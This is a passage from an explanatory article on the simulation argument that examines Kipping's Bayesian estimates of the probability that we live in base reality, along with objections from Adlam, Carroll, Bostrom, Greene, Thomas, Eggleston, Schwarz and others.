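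Adlam concludes that if one tries to settle the matter with bets, the "right" probabilities only reflect whom one cares about. In a case adapted from the philosopher David Albert, someone makes five copies of a person, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keeps them in a coma for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. On waking, each copy bets on which number it has before it can tell how heavy it is. If the copies want to maximize their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five have that number. If they care more about heavier copies, they should all bet on 10.

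The inhabitants of 311 different realities presumably wouldn't all have the same experiences, so Adlam's argument wouldn't apply directly. She replies that the number of inhabitants would then matter much less, because each could instead ask whether experiences like their own are compatible with being in a simulation.

Adlam allows that there may be a rational way to divide confidence between whole worlds, such as those of H_P and H_S. But she objects to assigning 1/311 as the chance that we are in base reality if H_S is true. If any value from 0 to 1 is rational for that chance, then with equal weights on H_P and H_S, the probability that we are simulated can be anything from zero to one half.

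## Updating on whether we have made simulations

Kipping's first calculation uses only our existence as evidence. We also know that nobody on Earth has yet made a simulated reality, since the characters in our video games aren't conscious. Kipping calculates how this fact changes the probability that we live in a simulation, and then how that probability would change if we made simulated realities.

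### None so far

The strength of this evidence depends on how many realities under H_S are nulliparous, meaning that they make no simulations. The quickest way to find this number is to count the parous realities, which do make simulations, and subtract them from the total. Each parous reality makes λ simulated realities, and no simulated reality is made by more than one parous reality, so N simulated realities require N/λ parous ones. In the running example, 310/10 = 31 of the 311 realities are parous, and the other 280 are nulliparous.

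Under H_S, the probability of being in a nulliparous reality is 280/311, or 0.9003. As the tree grows, this probability approaches (λ − 1)/λ, which is 0.9 here. Under H_P, the probability is 1. The Bayes factor is therefore about 0.9, which slightly favours H_P.

Kipping adds that base reality must be parous if H_S is true, because otherwise there would be no simulations at all. He infers that anyone in a nulliparous reality under H_S is simulated. All of the probability of base reality then comes from H_P, and with equal priors

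P(base) = 1 / (1 + (λ − 1)/λ) = 1/(2 − 1/λ)

| Simulations per parous reality (λ) | P(base) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.503 |

With λ = 2, about half of all realities under H_S make simulations, so the fact that we have made none counts noticeably against H_S. With λ = 100, 99 percent of them make none, and our record is what one would expect under either hypothesis. (The formula assumes a large tree, which for λ = 2 requires a p of at least one half.)

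### "Not yet" is not "never"

Kipping sorts realities by what happens over their whole history, but we know only that we have made no simulations *so far*. A base civilization that will one day run billions of simulations first goes through a long period in which it has run none, and people living then have the same evidence as we do.

To allow for this, let s be the share of people in a parous reality who live before its first simulation. Assume, as Kipping does elsewhere, that all realities have equally many people. In the example, the probability of "none yet" under H_S rises from 280/311 to (280 + 31s)/311, and base reality contributes s/311 of it. With equal priors,

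P(base) = (311 + s)/(591 + 31s)

If s is 0, this is 0.526, Kipping's nulliparous result. If half the people live before the first simulation, it is 0.514. If s is 1, it is 0.502, the result of his first calculation, because "none yet" is then true of everybody and so is not evidence. The result is close to even for any value of s.

Kipping explains why he left s out by discussing William Poundstone's 2019 book on the related doomsday argument, in which Poundstone separates people who live before the invention of simulation technology from those who live after it. Kipping objects that this requires counting people, which raises disputes about whom to count, and assuming that civilizations last long after the invention. But the value of s hardly matters for Kipping's own purpose, so he could have included it without settling either question.

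However, Kipping's claim that nulliparous people under H_S must be simulated is wrong. If s is one half, they have a 1 in 591 chance of being in base reality. If that chance were zero, inhabitants of base reality who knew where they were could conclude, merely from having made no simulations yet, that nobody in their world ever would, which is absurd. He also asks what would happen if we began making simulations "tomorrow", a question that makes sense only if people who have made none so far can still make them later.

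### What if we make some?

Suppose that we do succeed, and know that the inhabitants are conscious. Then H_P is false. We must be in one of the N/λ parous realities, and only one of them is base reality. Therefore

P(base) = λ/N

In the example, the probability that we are in base reality is 10/310 = 1/31, so the probability that we are simulated is 30/31, or 96.8 percent. With λ still at 10 and a billion simulated realities, the chance of base reality is one in 100 million. Kipping reports this jump to near certainty in his abstract.

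Kipping states the update backwards in the body of the paper. He writes that the probability that we live in a simulated reality would shift from just below one half to "just approaching zero", but according to his own equation, the probability of *base* reality approaches zero.

The jump combines two opposing effects. If we learned only that someone makes simulated realities, we would rule out H_P, and the chance that we are in base reality would fall from about one half to 1/311. Learning that *we* make them raises it to 1/31, because this rules out 280 simulated realities but not base reality. Within H_S, making simulations is evidence, by a factor of about λ, that we are *not* simulated. In Kipping's calculation, ruling out H_P outweighs this effect.

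### How deep the simulations go

The size of the second effect depends on whether simulated civilizations also make simulations (nesting). Here is the example again, with λ = 10 and p = 0.5, for trees of different depths.

| Generations (G) | Simulated realities (N) | Parous realities | P(base) once we make simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 310 | 31 | 0.032 |
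| 5 | 1,560 | 156 | 0.006 |

With G = 2, only base reality can produce simulations, so making one would prove that we are in base reality. The probability that we are simulated would then fall to zero, rather than rise to almost 1 as in Kipping's second result. He notes that λ/N approaches zero when G is large, but he doesn't discuss the case where G is small.

Nobody knows what G is. Suppose that, if H_S is true, G is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The share of parous realities is 1/11 in the shallow tree and 31/311 in the deep one. These are nearly equal, so our success would tell us almost nothing about which tree we are in. The chance of base reality would be

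(1/11 + 1/311) / (1/11 + 31/311) = 0.494

A 50 percent chance that simulations can't nest lowers the probability that we are simulated from 97 percent to 51 percent. Increasing λ doesn't restore the higher figure, because the probability that we live in base reality stays close to the probability that simulations don't nest. Kipping criticizes Musk for assuming that simulations exist, but his own near certainty depends on assuming that they nest.

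If simulators keep simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, as Bostrom suggests they might, most will be what he calls leaf nodes, which never run genuine simulations of their own. But if the base civilization runs a million simulations and just one in a thousand of them makes its own, 1,000 of the 1,001 simulating civilizations are themselves simulated. Our success in making simulations would make base reality the likelier answer only if the simulators prevented almost all simulated civilizations from running their own.

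### Carroll's puzzle

The idea behind Kipping's limit G is that at some level computing power becomes too scarce for realistic simulations. A young visitor at the philosopher David Chalmers's table raised this point at a physics conference in Banff in 2016. The physicist Sean Carroll turned the remark into a puzzle in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe.

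The popular argument is that we can easily imagine simulating many civilizations, and we are typical observers, so we are probably simulated. But typical observers are on the lowest level, which contains most of the realities (250 of 311 in the running example). Realities on that level can't make simulations, so if we are typical, we probably can't either, contrary to the argument's premise.

Carroll infers that one of the premises is false. He has some doubts that simulating a civilization is easy, but he mainly blames the assumption that we are typical, which he calls "more or less completely without justification". He argues that this assumption would be sensible if all observers were much alike, but they may differ greatly, and we know specific things about our own situation.

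Kipping replies that people on the lowest level could still make very detailed simulations, though not conscious ones. They would therefore suspect that conscious simulations are possible and arrive at Bostrom's three propositions just as we do. This explains why they would take the argument seriously, but it doesn't settle whether they would be right to do so.

Bostrom's answer to a similar objection is stronger. If we are simulated, then the reality above ours permits simulations, whatever our own computers can do. If we aren't, what we have learned about computers is true of base reality. It is therefore consistent to say that somebody can make simulated realities and that we can't. Carroll's puzzle is still a problem for anyone who argues as Musk does, by extrapolating from our own video games. If his conclusion is right and the tree resembles the one in the example, there is an 80 percent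 chance that we live in a reality where the extrapolation fails.

In Slate Star Codex's *The View From Ground Level*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who warns readers to treat his arguments of this kind as trolling, asked what such a place would look like to its inhabitants. He imagines a world where they can build any computer they like, but whose physics leaves out whatever produces consciousness. Their minds would run in the reality above, and their scientists would eventually understand everything except consciousness. Carroll's puzzle doesn't need such strange physics, because the limit he and Kipping have in mind is a shortage of computing power.

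### Would success show that we are simulated?

Bostrom wrote in New Scientist (2006) that if we were ever about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, we could conclude with a high degree of confidence that we are in one. He reasoned that this would be very strong evidence against his first two propositions, that almost no civilizations become able to run such simulations and that almost none of those that do want to run them. That would leave only the third, that we are almost certainly in a simulation.

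The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, agrees that we are most likely to be simulated when we are able to make simulations. In his example, a computer scientist named Margaret writes a program that will run millions of variations on her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it herself. When she has finished the program, she knows that the original Margaret finished it too. If she decides to run it, for reasons the original would share, she should expect that the original also ran it. In that case there are millions of simulated Margarets and one real one, so she is probably simulated and her decision will probably end her life.

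But if Margaret presses the button anyway and lives to read the results, she must be the original, because the program terminates every simulated Margaret who presses it. Bostrom and Greene are describing the moment before the simulations run, which simulated people can reach even if nesting is impossible. Having successfully run simulations can support the opposite conclusion. If all 311 civilizations in the running example were about to run simulations and 280 then failed or changed their minds, success would raise a civilization's probability of being in base reality, given H_S, from 1/311 to 1/31.

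*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the philosophy journal Analysis, draws a similar conclusion from computing power. An attempt to run a simulation inside a simulation can fail because the computers in the realities above can't support it. Base reality has no realities above it, so an attempt there has one less way to fail, and success is some evidence that we are there. The article adds that success is evidence against living in a simulation that prevents further simulations but for living in one that allows them, so the evidence is equivocal without a reason to favor one kind over the other.

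The same article extends Greene's worry about termination into an argument that hardly anyone will make simulations. Any civilization that isn't sure it is in base reality risks being shut down if it tries, and those able to try should understand the risk. This would lower the probability of H_S before anyone has made a simulation, but only to the extent that advanced civilizations take seriously the possibility that they are simulated.

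Thomas argues from expected ratios that the odds of our being simulated are high, but he denies that running simulations must raise those odds. He credits an important part of his case to *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013) by the philosopher Peter Lewis, who also thinks the simulation argument succeeds. In Thomas's example, a base civilization makes 100 simulated worlds, each of which makes 100 more that contain no simulations. The base world is certain to contain simulations, but about 99 percent of the simulated worlds contain none, so finding simulations in one's own world would be surprising if that world were simulated.

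The tree has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 worlds, and 101 of them contain simulations. For someone who already knows that the tree exists, finding simulations in their own world raises the chance of being in base reality from 1 in 10,101 to 1 in 101. This is strong evidence against being simulated, as Lewis and Thomas maintain, but the person is still 99 percent likely to be simulated.

Whether the probability rises or falls overall depends on its starting value. The self-indication assumption weights hypotheses by the number of observers they imply. In the running example, it gave a probability of 310/312 before we had made any simulations.

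| Rule for weighing H_S and H_P | P(simulated) at the start | P(simulated) once we make simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Kipping's equal weights | 0.498 | 0.968 |
| Self-indication | 0.994 | 0.968 |

Both rows end at 30/31. Under self-indication, H_P already had a probability of only 1/312, so ruling it out changes almost nothing, and the evidence for base reality within H_S outweighs that small change. The rules agree after the update because they differed only in the weight they gave H_P, which has now been ruled out. They would still disagree if the depth were unknown. If G is equally likely to be 2 or 4, self-indication favours the deeper tree because it has more simulating civilizations, and puts the probability that we are simulated at 94 percent instead of 51 percent.

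Thomas also questions what we would observe. Someone who discovers a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulations sees computers that "bleep and bloop", not the conscious beings supposedly inside them. This sight would be strong evidence that the discoverer is simulated only if it were much more probable in a simulated world than in base reality, and Thomas sees no reason why it would be. The same doubt applies when Kipping eliminates H_P, because that step requires us to know that our simulated people are conscious and don't merely behave as if they were.

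Bostrom points out that if our civilization came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, his first proposition would become less probable and the other two more so. On his account, the probability that we are simulated could rise for decades before anyone ran a simulation. If Lewis and Thomas are right, it might then drop somewhat on the day the simulation worked.

### We can't live in our own simulations

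In an essay on a Stanford University website, Brian Eggleston objects that the people we simulate can't raise the probability that we are simulated, because we made them and so know that we aren't among them. Only simulations run by another civilization could contain us, so the probability that we are simulated depends on how likely it is that such a civilization exists. If such a civilization is very unlikely to exist, Eggleston argues, the simulation argument no longer shows that we are probably simulated.

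In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about time. According to a simple version of the argument, there will be many simulated people in the future, so I am probably one of them, but I know that I am not in the future.

Kipping gets 1/31 by comparing the places in the tree where we might be, which doesn't require anyone to live in a simulation they made. If we are in base reality, the other 30 simulating civilizations are all below us. If we are in generation 2 or 3, a civilization above us already exists. Eggleston's objection does show how much the equal weights assume. Given H_S, anyone who is 310/311 sure that we are simulated must be equally sure that there is a world above ours, and our own simulations provide no direct evidence of one.

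Schwarz rejects the equal weights. He thinks rationality requires giving very little credence to possibilities in which our senses or scientific methods mislead us, however many people are in that position. If each simulated reality got a thousandth of the weight of base reality, the chance that we are in base reality in the running example would be 1/(1 + 30/1,000), or 97 percent, even after we had made simulations. With enough simulating civilizations in the tree, though, a thousandth would still be enough to make base reality unlikely.

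Cannon (2025), in *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator*, accepts Eggleston's exclusion of our own simulations but tries to restore the original conclusion. He assumes that feasible technologies tend to appear repeatedly among civilizations with similar physics, so if we can simulate worlds, others probably did so before us. Our success would show that the technology is feasible, but not that anyone existed before us to use it. The base civilization in Kipping's tree would be wrong if it reasoned as Cannon does, although the 30 simulated civilizations that make simulations would be right.
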